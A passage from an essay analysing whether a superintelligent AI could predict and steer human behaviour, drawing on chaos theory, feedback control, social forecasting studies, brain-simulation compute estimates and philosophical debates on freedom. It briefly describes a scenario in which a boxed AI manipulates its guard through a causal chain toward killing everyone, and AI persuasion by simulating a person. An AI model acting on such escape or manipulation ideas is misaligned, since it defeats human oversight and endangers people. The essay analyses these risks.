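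The argument about persuasion has a similar weakness, because an AI could persuade Anna without simulating her brain cell by cell. It could run a rougher simulation a thousand times for each message and pick the message that persuaded her most often. The simulation would only need to get right how often each message works. AI Impacts replies that these frequencies might themselves change chaotically, but makes no strong claim that they do. In the experiments with two squares, programs steered people to the target about 70 per cent of the time without modelling any nerve cells.

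Chaos is a bigger problem for long forecasts. People make many close decisions, such as whether to leave the house now or in a minute, and some of them determine whom they meet. An AI that could predict all of Anna's firm preferences might still be unable to predict where she will work in ten years.

### Steering with short forecasts

Professional pinball players do very well despite the 12-bounce limit. Heninger explains that they avoid the chaotic parts of the board by catching the ball on a flipper, then aiming it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flipper. He takes this as evidence that chaos limits skill, since players do best where they can predict the ball. The main reply is that this limit hardly affects the score, because players can hit the ball again long before 12 bounces and don't need to predict that far ahead.

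The 12-bounce calculation applies only to a ball that nobody touches. Suppose a machine could measure the ball's position to within 0.1 mm and push it back on course just as precisely. If it did this after every third bounce, the error would grow to 12.5 mm before each correction reduced it to 0.1 mm, so the machine could keep the ball on its planned path indefinitely. If it made corrections only after every fourth bounce, the error would reach 62.5 mm, which is too much. For a controller that can intervene repeatedly, the horizon is the longest safe time between corrections.

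This is *feedback*, which means correcting the conditions as results come in instead of relying on one long forecast. Suppose the official wants 40 per cent of commuters to drive, and the share who drive is again 0.8 − 0.1 × the toll in dollars, but the official doesn't know this formula. The official starts with a $2 toll and raises it each month by five cents for every percentage point the share is above the target. The share falls from 60 per cent to 50, then 45, then 42.5, and keeps approaching 40. If a new railway later changes people's habits, the same rule will usually bring the share back to the target.

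Feedback still requires some knowledge of how people respond. If the official raised the toll by 25 cents for each point, it would jump from $2 to $7, only 10 per cent of commuters would drive, and the next correction would overshoot in the other direction. The official also has to know which way a change will push people. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes congestion worse across a network because of how drivers choose their routes. An official who kept responding to congestion by building roads could keep making it worse. Xu and colleagues think an intervention based on a theory that can't predict well will probably fail. Feedback reduces this risk when the theory gets at least the direction and rough size of the next response right.

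### Controlling chaos with small nudges

In chaotic systems, small corrections can have large effects. A chaotic system typically contains infinitely many repeating patterns, called periodic orbits, that it could follow forever if nothing disturbed it. These orbits are unstable, so the system comes close to one and then drifts away. In *Controlling Chaos*, Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990) showed how to use small corrections to keep the system on one of these orbits.

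1. Record how the system behaves, and use the record to find some of its unstable orbits. This does not require knowing the equations that govern the system.
2. Choose the orbit that gives the best results.
3. Wait until the system comes close to this orbit by itself.
4. Each time the system comes round, slightly adjust one setting, such as a voltage, so that it moves back towards the orbit.

The controller has to wait because its nudges are small. Suppose the system's distance from the orbit doubles each time round, and a nudge can move it by at most 1 cm. If the system is 0.5 cm away, the distance grows to 1 cm and the nudge cancels it. If the system is 2 cm away, the distance grows to 4 cm and the nudge only reduces it to 3 cm, which is further away than before. Ott and colleagues found that the average wait gets longer as the largest permitted nudge gets smaller. Random noise can also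 knock the system off the orbit, and the controller must then wait again. In their simulations, weak noise did this only occasionally.

Experimenters soon used the method on a physical system. The review *The control of chaos* also covers "targeting", which means bringing a system close to a chosen state instead of waiting for it to arrive. Ott and colleagues suggest that chaos can be an advantage to a controller, because small nudges can hold a chaotic system in any of many different patterns but barely change a system that already repeats itself.

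Methods that control a system with small nudges do not try to create orbits very different from those it already has, so the controller chooses from a reachable set that the system provides. Applying these methods to a society would be much harder than applying them to a machine. Nobody has a list of a society's repeating patterns, if it has any, and people, unlike machines, may change their behaviour when they notice someone nudging them.

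### When short forecasts can replace long ones

*Prediction* (Millner and Heyen, 2018) models how much a planner loses by being unable to see far ahead. In each period, the planner chooses the level of something, such as a tax, whose best level keeps changing. The planner loses the square of the gap between the chosen level and the best one, plus an amount proportional to the square of any change it makes. If a change of 1 causes a loss of 1 unit, a sudden change of 10 causes a loss of 100, while ten changes of 1 cause a total loss of 10. Early warning is therefore valuable because it lets the planner change the level gradually.

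In every period, the planner receives new forecasts of all future periods. Millner and Heyen imagined giving the planner a fixed amount of accuracy to divide among forecasts of different lengths. The planner put most of it into forecasts one to four periods ahead, even if the distant future was much more uncertain than the near future. Very little went to forecasts more than ten periods ahead, even if changing course was very expensive. A vague forecast of period ten does little harm when the planner will have a better one in period eight and an even better one in period nine. When Millner and Heyen ignored these updates, long forecasts often looked more valuable than short ones.

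The result depends on the planner being able to adjust repeatedly. The AEA article contrasts this with a farmer who must choose a crop at the start of the season and can't switch a couple of months later. The farmer needs a forecast for the whole season. Many of a controller's decisions are like the farmer's, such as where to build a bridge or whether to start a war.

A more basic difficulty in applying the model to a controller is that Millner and Heyen assume the planner adapts to changes it does not cause. They say their lessons apply less well to large actors whose decisions affect how uncertain their surroundings are. A government setting a tax for a whole country is such an actor, and a superintelligent AI managing everyone's environment would be a more extreme one. Its interventions might make the future easier to predict, for example by keeping people away from close calls, or harder,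 by provoking reactions nobody has seen before. In the model, a planner who can keep adapting often needs little foresight. This is plausibly true of a controller too, and the pinball machine is an example, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

### What feedback cannot do

A controller that relies on feedback can keep about 40 per cent of commuters driving for the next ten years, but it can't arrange today for Anna to cross the bridge at 8:14 on a particular morning ten years from now. It would have to keep correcting her course as the date approached, and it couldn't guarantee at the outset that a suitable correction would always be available.

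AI Impacts describes a plan that depends on fixing distant details in advance. An AI locked in a box says something to its human guard that slightly changes the tone of voice he uses with the next person he meets, starting a long chain of events that ends with factories that can kill everyone. Chaos makes the plan hopeless, because some event in the chain will depend on details that nobody could have known. But if the AI could keep talking to the guard, it could correct its plan after each step, and the argument from chaos would be much weaker.

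Feedback also requires the controller to see the results and act on them before the errors grow too large. AI Impacts points out that correcting chaos inside a brain would require very precise inputs at points within it, more than once a second. Nobody could do this with tolls or advertisements. A controller using those tools can still influence which choice Anna makes, but it can't determine every passing thought that leads to it.

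These limits matter for Yudkowsky's picture of a superintelligence that sets up a world with better rules and then fades from view. If it really stops intervening, it can no longer correct its errors, so it controls particular events only as far ahead as it can predict them. It could still predict and influence general features of the more distant future, just as someone who doesn't know next month's weather can know that January will be colder than July. To secure particular outcomes further ahead, it has to keep adjusting the rules, which can give it much more control. An AI that sets the background only once therefore controls less of what follows than the original argument implies.

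### Predicting a total without predicting anyone

As with the coin-tossing commuters, a total can be easy to predict even when nobody can predict the individuals. Suppose a million people each decide independently whether to cycle, and each has a 60 per cent chance of doing so. The standard deviation of the share who cycle is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000,000) ≈ 0.0005

or about 0.05 percentage points. The share will fall within 0.1 percentage points of 60 per cent about 95 times in 100. The official still can't do better than guess that each person will cycle, and will be wrong about 400,000 of them.

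The calculation depends on people deciding independently. If their decisions are linked, the errors no longer cancel out. Suppose the correlation between any two people's decisions is just 0.01, which would be almost impossible to notice in any pair. The standard deviation for the million people then rises to 4.9 percentage points, the same as for 100 people who decide independently, and adding more people would barely reduce it.

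A forecaster can easily account for some links between people's choices. If everyone is less likely to cycle in the rain, the official can check the weather. Copying is harder to account for, because the influence people share then comes from their own earlier choices.

In a hypothetical online shop, two songs start with one download each. Every new customer picks one of the previous downloads at random and downloads the same song. After a million customers, the first song's share of downloads is equally likely to be anything from almost 0% to almost 100%. The share settles down over time, so someone who watches the first few thousand downloads can forecast the later share quite well. But someone forecasting at the start can't narrow it down at all, even if they know exactly how customers choose.

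The same sensitivity makes the shop easy to steer. If the owner adds ten fake downloads of the first song before anyone arrives, its expected final share rises from 50 per cent to about 92 per cent. Adding them after a million real downloads would make almost no difference. When people copy each other, a controller can therefore change what they do with a small early intervention, even if it could not have predicted what they would do when left alone. Real customers also have tastes of their own, which should make them easier to predict and harder to steer.

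### Eight versions of the same music market

Nobody can rerun a real market to find out whether a hit song would succeed again. Salganik, Dodds and Watts, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), got round this by building a website with several parallel histories. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. People could listen to a song, rate it and then download it.

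The website randomly assigned each visitor to an independent group or to one of eight "worlds". Visitors in the independent group saw only the names of the bands and songs. Visitors in a world also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads, and random assignment gave the worlds similar groups of people, so the worlds began under identical conditions.

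Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. The second time, visitors to the eight worlds saw them in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, which made other people's choices much harder to ignore. The researchers used each song's popularity in the independent group as a measure of its quality.

When people could see others' choices, popular songs became more popular and unpopular songs became less popular, in all eight worlds and in both experiments. Which songs became hits also varied between worlds, and a song's share of downloads differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the independent group. Both effects were stronger when the website ranked the songs. Quality still mattered, since the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other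 result was possible.

Salganik and colleagues conclude that this unpredictability is inherent in the process, and that knowing more about the songs or the people would not remove it. This is convincing for someone who knows only what listeners are like on average, as a record company might, but less clear for a controller with exact prediction. The worlds contained different people, who arrived in different orders. Someone who knew the order of arrival and how each visitor would respond to every possible set of download counts could have worked out each world's result in advance. But that knowledge would have to be nearly perfect, because one wrong prediction about an early visitor would make the predicted download counts wrong for everyone after them.

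The experiment also shows that a controller can influence the general features of an outcome even when its details are unpredictable. The website's designers made success more unequal by switching from a grid to a ranked list, without favouring any particular song or knowing which would win.

### Forecasting individual lives

Predicting the course of one person's life requires details, and averages help much less. The best-known test is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. It used a long-running study of American families with a child born around 2000. Researchers received thousands of facts about each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine, and had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, whether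 the family had been evicted and how much material hardship it faced.

The 160 teams that took part used everything from simple statistics to complex machine learning, and the organisers tested their models on families whose results had been held back. A score of 0 meant doing no better than guessing the average for everyone, and 1 meant perfect prediction. The best models scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Even at 0.2, the typical error was only about 11 per cent smaller than from guessing the average. The best models did only slightly better than a simple one that used four facts about each family.

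The teams tended to make their largest errors on the same families, whichever method they used. To find out why, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024). They distinguish two sources of error. One is missing information, because important events happened after the data ended or the survey omitted or badly measured something that mattered. The other is that a few thousand families are too few for a model to learn how so many facts combine.

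A more powerful controller could reduce both kinds of error. A platform with daily records of millions of people would have far more information than a survey that visited each family every few years. But it would still have to predict events that hadn't happened yet, and errors in those predictions would add to the rest. The challenge is therefore good evidence that ordinary social data can't predict a life six years ahead, but much weaker evidence about what a superintelligent AI could do. Forecasts of totals can also be accurate even when forecasts for individual families are poor. A city might predict quite closely how many families will be evicted next year without knowing which ones.

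### Forecasting world events

Forecasting contests test predictions about society more directly, by having entrants forecast elections, conflicts, prices and similar events. Some are open to both people and AI systems, so the two can be compared on the same questions.

Such a comparison ranks the forecasters but doesn't measure how much better anyone could do. If AI systems and the best human forecasters tied, both might be close to the limit of what anyone could know about the questions in advance, or the AI systems might still be improving and about to overtake the humans. A few more years of results would help distinguish these possibilities. The formula for the prediction horizon suggests that, where events are chaotic, further improvements will mostly make short-range forecasts more accurate and only slightly extend how far ahead anyone can predict.

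Contests of this kind also mostly reward unconditional forecasts, whereas a controller needs conditional ones, which are harder to check. A government deciding whether to raise a tax, for example, can test only the forecast for the option it chooses. A forecaster could have an excellent record in contests and still be poor at comparing the conditions a controller has to choose between.

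## Counting the cost of exact prediction

A controller with exact prediction needs a separate forecast for every condition it might set. The official must learn what Anna is like now, compute what she would do under each condition, and search the conditions for the one with the best result. Roughly:

total cost = cost of learning the present state + (number of conditions tried × cost of computing one response)

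### Reading a brain

The most thorough way to learn how Anna would respond is to copy everything relevant from her brain into a computer. Nobody can do this yet. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), no method has recorded every signal from more than 90 per cent of an animal's nerve cells at once, in any species. Researchers can map a brain's wiring in fine detail, but only after death, by cutting the brain into slices tens of nanometres thick. Storing the wiring of one human brain would take between 10^15 and 10^20 bytes. Even at the lower figure, maps of eight billion brains would need about 500 times the world's digital storage in 2025.

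A superintelligent AI might overcome these practical limits. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, asks whether physics also sets a limit that no technology could overcome. The no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics rules out any process that turns one system in an unknown quantum state into two systems in that state. Measuring the state first doesn't help, because a measurement reveals only part of the information and generally destroys the rest. Aaronson suggests that this could protect some decisions from prediction:

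1. A particle reaches Anna's brain in a quantum state that nobody could have worked out from earlier observations. It would have to come from the early universe. If it came from a laser, a predictor could study the laser instead.
2. The particle affects whether a tiny channel in a nerve cell opens, and so whether the cell fires.
3. Chaos in the brain amplifies this difference until it changes a decision.
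4. A predictor can't learn the particle's state without disturbing it, so it can't predict the decision.

The predictor would not even know the odds, which it would know for a coin or a radioactive atom. Aaronson claims only that known physics allows this, not that brains work this way. The idea also requires that the amplification take something like seconds, not a year, and that the particle have no other effects a predictor could measure.

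If Aaronson is right, the response function is especially hard to learn, because testing several conditions on Anna requires several copies of her in the same starting state. Physicists can transfer an unknown quantum state, but the transfer destroys the original. An official who somehow moved Anna's state to a laboratory could test the toll on it, but would have no second copy to test the cycle lane on.

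The main reply is that people's behaviour may not depend on such fine detail. *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, a later talk by Aaronson, describes a possible "clean digital abstraction layer", in which nerve cells either fire or don't and quantum events are only background noise. A controller could then copy everything that mattered, just as one can copy a computer file without recording the position of every electron in the disk. Aaronson thinks only neuroscience can settle which view is correct.

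As with chaos in the brain, the reply is more persuasive for Anna's firm preferences than for her close decisions, and exact prediction has to cover both. Aaronson imagines a machine that correctly predicts what most people will eat for dinner, which films they will watch and which socks they will wear, but regularly fails to predict the decisions that change their lives.

### Simulating one brain, then eight billion

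Suppose the official has read Anna's brain and wants to compute her response. Researchers usually measure the computing power needed in operations per second, where an operation is one step of arithmetic. Brains don't work in arithmetic steps, so the estimate depends on what counts as an operation. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) gives two possibilities: one operation each time a nerve cell could fire, or as many as it takes to model the cell's inner workings accurately.

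Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, finds estimates from 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second plausible. Carlsmith thinks 10^15 is more likely than not to be enough, and gives less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 is needed. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) still gives a range of 10^15 to 10^17 and says the question has no canonical answer.

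These figures estimate the computation needed to match what a brain can do, not to predict a particular person. A chess program can play as well as Anna without choosing the moves she would. Predicting her exactly must take at least as much computation as matching her abilities, because a program that could predict all her answers could also give them. It might take far more. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computation needed to reproduce a human brain at different levels of detail. As AI Impacts (2015) reports, the three levels that participants in their workshop found most plausible would take 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 operations per second. Modelling the random motion of individual molecules would take about 10^43, the highest estimate in AI Impacts' later survey.

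If predicting one person takes 10^15 operations per second, a year of about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds takes about 3.15 × 10^22 operations. For eight billion people, the total is about 2.5 × 10^32. That is about 2.5 million times as many as an AI training run of 10^26 operations, and about 2,500 times the rough figure of 10^29 operations that *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's economic effects, derives from a 2023 estimate of the world's computing resources.

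The answer changes enormously with the assumption:

| Level of detail | Operations per second for one brain | Operations for everyone for a year | Equivalent training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching abilities, low estimate | 10^13 | 2.5 × 10^30 | 25,000 |
| Matching abilities, middle estimate | 10^15 | 2.5 × 10^32 | 2.5 million |
| Matching abilities, high estimate | 10^17 | 2.5 × 10^34 | 250 million |
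| Network of firing nerve cells | 10^18 | 2.5 × 10^35 | 2.5 billion |
| Electrical activity within cells | 10^22 | 2.5 × 10^39 | 2.5 × 10^13 |
| Chemistry within cells | 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^42 | 2.5 × 10^16 |
| Random motion of molecules | 10^43 | 2.5 × 10^60 | 2.5 × 10^34 |

Each row gives the computation needed to test one environment. A controller comparing a thousand environments would need a thousand times as much, and would also have to simulate the weather, the buses and everything else that people respond to.

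At 10^15 operations per second, simulating only Anna for a year would take about 1/3,000 of the compute used in the training run. At 10^25, simulating her alone would take more compute than simulating everyone at 10^15. Whether exact prediction is feasible therefore depends less on how many people the controller wants to predict than on how much detail the simulation needs, and nobody knows how much that is.

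Existing brain models leave out a lot. Zanichelli and colleagues report that one team used 14,000 graphics processors to run a highly simplified model on the scale of a human brain. They also estimate what two more standard designs would require, but neither design includes the lasting changes in connections between neurons that let people form new memories. A simulation of Anna without these changes could not learn from Monday's traffic jam, so it would poorly predict what she would do on Tuesday.

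### Processes without shortcuts

A controller could avoid much of this computation if it could calculate Anna's decision without simulating everything that leads up to it. Some processes allow this. For example, a person can add the whole numbers from one to a million by doing 999,999 additions, or by multiplying 1,000,000 by 1,000,001 and halving the result.

Other processes seem to have no such shortcut. In the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, each square on a grid is either live or dead. At each step, a live square stays live if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead square becomes live if exactly three are. The rules are simple, but nobody knows a formula that gives the pattern after a million steps from any starting point. In general, people have to run the game to find out.

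*Computational irreducibility* is the claim that, for some processes, no method reaches the result in fewer steps than the process itself. Unlike chaos, irreducibility doesn't depend on errors in measuring the starting state, so predicting an irreducible process would take a lot of computation even from a perfectly known start. A faster computer could still predict the result by running through the same steps before the real process finished.

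*The Structure of Opacity* (2025) points out that no general procedure can determine whether a process has a shortcut, and that proving a process irreducible, meaning that it has none, is extremely difficult. People usually conclude that no shortcut exists because they have looked for one and failed to find it. The essay's example is a neural network that evaluates chess positions without looking ahead. It reached grandmaster level in fast games but remained weaker than the program it had learned from, which does look ahead. Its partial shortcut was good enough to beat most people but did not always give the right move.

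Whether a shortcut exists also depends on what we want to predict. Physicists can calculate the pressure of a gas without following its molecules, but they can't use that calculation to predict which molecule will hit a particular spot on the container. Similarly, knowing that Anna hates getting wet may be enough to predict that she won't cycle in a storm, even if predicting her exact thoughts would require simulating every nerve cell.

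### Searching without trying everything

Even if predicting each response takes little computation, there may be far too many conditions to try. In the experiments with two squares, the controller had to place 25 rewards on each square over 100 clicks. There are about 2.4 × 10^23 ways to do this for one square, and squaring that number gives the roughly 6 × 10^46 possible schedules that Dan and Loewenstein report for both.

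Suppose a person clicks squares for rewards in a five-minute session, and simulating that person takes 10^15 operations per second. Testing one reward schedule would take 3 × 10^17 operations, and testing them all to find the best would take about 1.8 × 10^64. That is about 7 × 10^31 times as many operations as simulating everyone on Earth for a year.

An optimizer tests only a tiny fraction of the 6 × 10^46 possible schedules. One common method starts with any schedule and tests every change that moves a single reward to an empty click in the same square. Each square has 25 rewards and 75 empty clicks, so there are 2 × 25 × 75 = 3,750 such changes. The optimizer keeps the best one and repeats until no change helps. If this takes 200 rounds, the optimizer runs 750,000 tests. But it may stop at a schedule that no single move can improve, even though a very different schedule would work better.

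A simple model of the person also reduces the computation needed. If a learner's next click depends only on its current estimates of how good the two squares are, the controller can ignore how the learner arrived at them. If the controller rounds each estimate to one of 100 levels, there are 10,000 pairs of estimates, 676 combinations of rewards left to place, and 100 clicks, or about 680 million situations. On an ordinary computer, a program that adapts the rewards as it goes can find the best move in every situation by working backwards from the last click.

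Both methods depend on patterns in the response function. The first works when similar schedules have similar effects, and the second works when many different histories leave the learner in the same state. If the response to each schedule were unrelated to the responses to all the others, no method could reliably find the best schedule without testing nearly all of them.

A controller that searches this way never learns most of the response function, but it only needs one condition that works. If one schedule in a thousand produces the desired result, the controller will need about a thousand random tries on average to find one.

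### Predicting a world that contains the predictor

Suppose the official now uses the computer to predict the whole town for a year and adjusts the toll every month according to its forecasts. The toll affects what people do, so an exact forecast must include the computer's own future output. If the computer simulated itself in full, the simulated computer would have to simulate another computer, and so on forever. If its calculations also had no shortcut, it couldn't predict its December output any sooner than by running those calculations.

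The official can avoid this by choosing a simple policy in advance. If the toll will be $5 all year whatever the computer forecasts, the computer can treat the toll as fixed and doesn't need to predict itself. A feedback rule that ties the toll to the traffic would also work, because the computer can apply the rule to its simulated town. A controller can reduce the computation needed to model it, but only by giving up more complicated responses to the year's events.

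Rival predictors cause a similar problem. Suppose the town across the river runs the buses and also has a powerful computer. The official's best toll depends on the bus fare, and the other town's best fare depends on the toll, so each computer has to predict what the other will predict.

Sometimes a little algebra can replace this endless chain. If each town's best price is $1 plus half of the other's, the only consistent answer is that both charge $2. But if the other town gains by surprising the official, it will try to charge whatever the official doesn't expect, and there may be no consistent pair of definite prices. Each computer might then have to calculate further than the other, as with Ben and the official in Lewis and Richardson's argument. A superintelligent AI might easily calculate further than its human rivals, but two equally capable AIs could not both calculate further than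 each other.

### When the simulation may be a person

Exact prediction may also harm simulated people, a problem Bostrom calls "mind crime". If a simulation of a person is detailed enough, it may itself be a person, with experiences that matter as much as anyone else's. An AI that simulated people to see how they would respond might then create enormous numbers of people, make some of them suffer, and delete them when it had its answer.

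Comparing many environments makes this problem worse. To choose the best of a thousand by exact simulation, a controller would have to simulate eight billion people in each, including the ones it rejected because they made people miserable. If the simulated people were conscious, eight trillion of them would have lived through the test. The real population would live only in the chosen environment, presumably one of the better ones.

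People disagree about which predictions would create a person. Aaronson thinks no test could distinguish a perfect predictor of someone from a second copy of them, since both would respond to every situation exactly as the person would. He also argues that reliably predicting even one choice could require such a copy. Anna could decide whether to cycle by counting the letters in a childhood friend's name, so a predictor that had to be right whatever she based her decision on might need everything in her memory. This argument is much weaker for everyday choices, which people seldom make this way.

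Others might say it matters how a program produces its answers. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which only has to match a brain's outputs, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on those causes could object to emulating Anna but not to predicting her with a statistical model. Someone who thinks no computer program can be conscious would object to neither.

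A controller that cared about people would have a reason to avoid detailed simulations until this was settled. It could use rougher models, though nobody knows how rough they would have to be to remove the risk.

### Settling for less than exact prediction

Rougher models are also much easier to build. A controller could learn from records of what people have done instead of reading their brains. Its predictions would be less accurate in unfamiliar situations, as with the models trained on psychology experiments. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary, which contains far too little information to reconstruct the writer's brain. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary didn't mention, it would probably make one up.

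A controller who relies on approximate prediction also gives up certainty, which matters more in some cases than in others. Suppose the official wants to keep 100 drivers off the bridge during a marathon and finds an offer that each will accept with 99 per cent probability. If the drivers decide independently, the chance that all 100 will stay away is only about 37 per cent. The offer would be excellent for reducing traffic on an ordinary day, but it is too unreliable to protect runners.

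Here direct control would take less effort and be safer. The official could put a barrier across the bridge for the day and stop every car without predicting what the drivers would do. Direct control tends to take less effort when the controller only wants to prevent one action, when this is physically easy, and when even a single failure would be serious.

The comparison changes if the official wants 10,000 people to cycle to work for years. Suppose forcing them would take one guard per person, each paid $100 a morning. This would cost $1 million a day, so a $5 million cycle lane would pay for itself in five days if it led everyone to cycle. If it led only 9,000 to cycle, it would still be far cheaper than guarding everyone, and the official would have to decide whether guarding the other 1,000 was worth $100,000 a day.

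## Deciding whose choice the result is

Suppose the official has found a condition that works and that the town can afford. The toll and the lane are in place, and Anna cycles to work. The official picked this outcome from a list of possible ones, and Anna decided to cycle, so each can say that the outcome came about through their own choice.

The official would have taken the choice away from Anna if the planning had made her decision unfree. The official might also have taken it away if she would have ended up cycling no matter what she was like. Philosophers have argued mostly about freedom, while Yudkowsky's example of the $250 gift is about whether the person makes a difference to the outcome.

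### Complete control over another person

In 2009 Zimmerman argued that if God could get any possible person to do any possible action by arranging their circumstances, none of those people would be free. This was an objection to Molinists, who think God can use middle knowledge to steer people and still leave them free. Bergmann analyzes the argument in detail.

1. According to Molinists, the facts about how people would respond could have been different, and God has no influence over them.
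2. These facts could therefore have turned out so that every action open to anyone would follow from some circumstance God could arrange.
3. God would then have complete control over everyone, so nobody would be free.
4. But Molinism implies that these people would be free, because nothing would cause their actions.
5. So Molinism is false.

In this scenario, every person's column in the table of responses would contain every action, so the people Zimmerman imagines place no limit on what God can get them to do. Ben does limit what the official can get him to do, because his column doesn't contain cycling.

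In Zimmerman's favourite example, God controls people through specks of dust that existed before the Big Bang. If the dust lies in one pattern, a certain person will freely do one thing billions of years later, and if it lies in another, the person will freely do something else. Bergmann answers that Molinists can reject this by saying that a circumstance matters to a choice only if it is part of the chooser's state of mind or can affect it, and the dust meets neither condition. But he accepts that this doesn't defeat the argument, because God might have the same complete control through things that do affect people's minds, such as what they see and hear.

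The second step relies on the principle that any consistent combination of response facts could have been the true one. The Molinist William Lane Craig rejects this principle. Kvanvig agrees with him in *Molinism*, a review of a book in which Craig and Zimmerman debate the argument. But he adds that Molinists use such combinations themselves, for example in Plantinga's reply to the problem of evil, so they should say what weaker principle they rely on.

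The third step would apply to any controller, including an AI that could get people to do anything. Zimmerman is tempted to say that being free simply includes not being under someone else's complete control, but he admits, "I do not see how to prove this." Instead, he tells stories about controlled people, hoping readers will agree that these people are not free. Flint replied in 2015 that Zimmerman had given no argument that complete control and freedom conflict, and that the stories should not persuade anyone who was well informed and undecided.

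Flint also gives a reason to think that controlled people could be free. Suppose it is true that Anna would freely cycle if there were a lane, and the official builds one. If she cycles freely, she is able not to, and if she didn't, the statement about her would have been false. So she has power over the fact that the official relied on, and the official doesn't. She has this power only when the condition actually comes about, so it doesn't extend to what she would have done if the toll had been $50. Zimmerman grants the point for the sake of argument and still thinks that someone under complete control isn't free.

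Bergmann argues that complete manipulability is no worse for freedom than the ordinary kind. In the Gospel of Luke, Jesus sends his disciples to fetch a donkey and tells them what to say to its owner, apparently knowing that the man will then give it up. If the owner acts freely, it would be strange if he stopped being free because God could also have got him, and everyone else, to do anything at all. Zimmerman agrees that the two cases stand or fall together, but he concludes that neither person is free, while Bergmann is inclined to think that both are. Because both accept the comparison, it can't settle their dispute, but it does count against the view that manipulability takes away freedom only when it is complete.

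Bergmann's other replies are about whether such control would be wrong. He thinks the word "manipulation" suggests selfish motives and harm, which would be absent if God were perfectly good. He also points out that Zimmerman is an open theist, who believes that God doesn't know in advance everything that free people will do. Even this God would understand people's motives and weaknesses far better than any parent or con artist does, and could arrange their surroundings accordingly. If a loving God may steer people that well, Bergmann sees no reason why steering them perfectly would be wrong. This may be a good defence of God's character, but it doesn't answer Zimmerman's question, because a kind controller could still leave people unfree, and it gives little comfort to people whose controller may not be good.

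One reason to doubt Zimmerman's third step is that anyone who responds sensibly to reasons is easy to steer. Anna would walk if her car broke down, stay at home in a flood and run out of her office if it caught fire. Someone who controlled enough of her surroundings could get her to do many things because she notices what is happening and acts on it. She would be no freer if nothing could change her mind. The dust example is disturbing because a pattern of dust gives nobody a reason to do anything. This suggests that freedom depends more on how a controller gets someone to act than on how many actions it could bring about.

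Kvanvig traces the disagreement to two ideas of freedom. Zimmerman thinks an act is not free if another person controls it, even if that person doesn't cause it. Craig asks whether the act is "up to me". Both descriptions could fit Anna, since it may be up to her whether she uses the lane even though the official controls the outcome by choosing whether to build it.

Craig compares God to police running a sting operation. They know what a suspect would do if someone offered him drugs, so they arrange the offer, and he buys. Craig sees no reason to think that their knowledge and planning make the purchase unfree. His argument is convincing for one purchase, but the police control only one evening of the man's life and could have left him alone. A controller that set all his conditions might have been able to choose between an evening when he would buy drugs and one when he would volunteer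 for a charity. The man could act freely on either evening and still have no say in which one he gets.

### When earlier facts fully explain an act

Climenhaga and Rubio (2021), in *Molinism*, also argue that Molinism would leave people unfree, but their argument doesn't depend on the idea of control. They draw the Molinist account as a diagram in which each arrow means that one fact influences another. In simplified form, it is:

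facts about how Eve would respond → God's knowledge of them → God's decision about what to create → Eve's circumstances → Eve's act

A fact is "prior" to another if a path of arrows leads from the first to the second. A set of facts fully explains an act if every fact in the set is prior to the act, the facts together guarantee the act, and anything further back influences the act only through them.

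Suppose God decides that a serpent will tempt Eve, and it is a fact that she would sin if one did. Together, the decision and the fact guarantee her sin, and both are prior to it. Climenhaga and Rubio conclude that they fully explain it, perhaps along with something that influences both Eve and the facts about how she would respond. The same kind of explanation applies to everything Eve did earlier that affected whether she would sin. Their other premise is that someone doesn't act freely if a single set of facts fully explains both the act and everything the person did to influence it. On these premises, Eve did not sin freely.

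The argument doesn't apply to every kind of foreknowledge. If God simply sees that Eve sins, God's knowledge depends on her act, so nothing prior to the act guarantees it. But, as Hasker argued, such knowledge would come too late to help God decide whether to send the serpent. God can use knowledge of Eve's response to steer her only if the facts about how she would respond come before the decision, and according to Climenhaga and Rubio, this order makes her unfree.

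A human or machine controller would have to work out Anna's response function from facts about her, such as her habits or the state of her brain. If it could do this exactly, those facts would already guarantee what she would do under each condition. Anyone who accepts the premise about full explanation should then conclude that she isn't free. But she would be just as unfree if the lane had come about by accident, because the lane and the facts about her would still fully explain her cycling. On this view, exact prediction would reveal that Anna's choices are unfree without making them so. It also doesn't follow that the act belongs to the official, since much of the explanation consists of facts about Anna that the official did not create.

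*Determinism* is the claim that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. *Compatibilists* think people can be free and responsible even if determinism is true, and *incompatibilists* think they can't. Molinists are traditionally incompatibilists, but *Are We Free to Break the Laws of Providence?* argues that they have to accept that someone can be free with respect to an act even though God has ensured how it will turn out. Kvanvig similarly suggests that Molinists may be closer to compatibilists than people have supposed. Molinists can still say that nothing causes Anna to cycle, but this gives her no more influence over what the controller gets.

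### Manipulated and designed people

Compatibilists usually say a person is responsible for a decision if it came about in the right way. For example, it should reflect what the person wants, and the person should have been able to respond to good reasons for doing something else. Incompatibilists have tested this idea with stories in which a controller arranges for somebody to meet all such conditions.

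The philosopher Derk Pereboom published the best-known series of stories in 2001. According to a summary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a man called Professor Plum kills someone called White for personal advantage in all four stories, and only the origin of his decision changes.

| Case | Where Plum's decision comes from |
|---|---|
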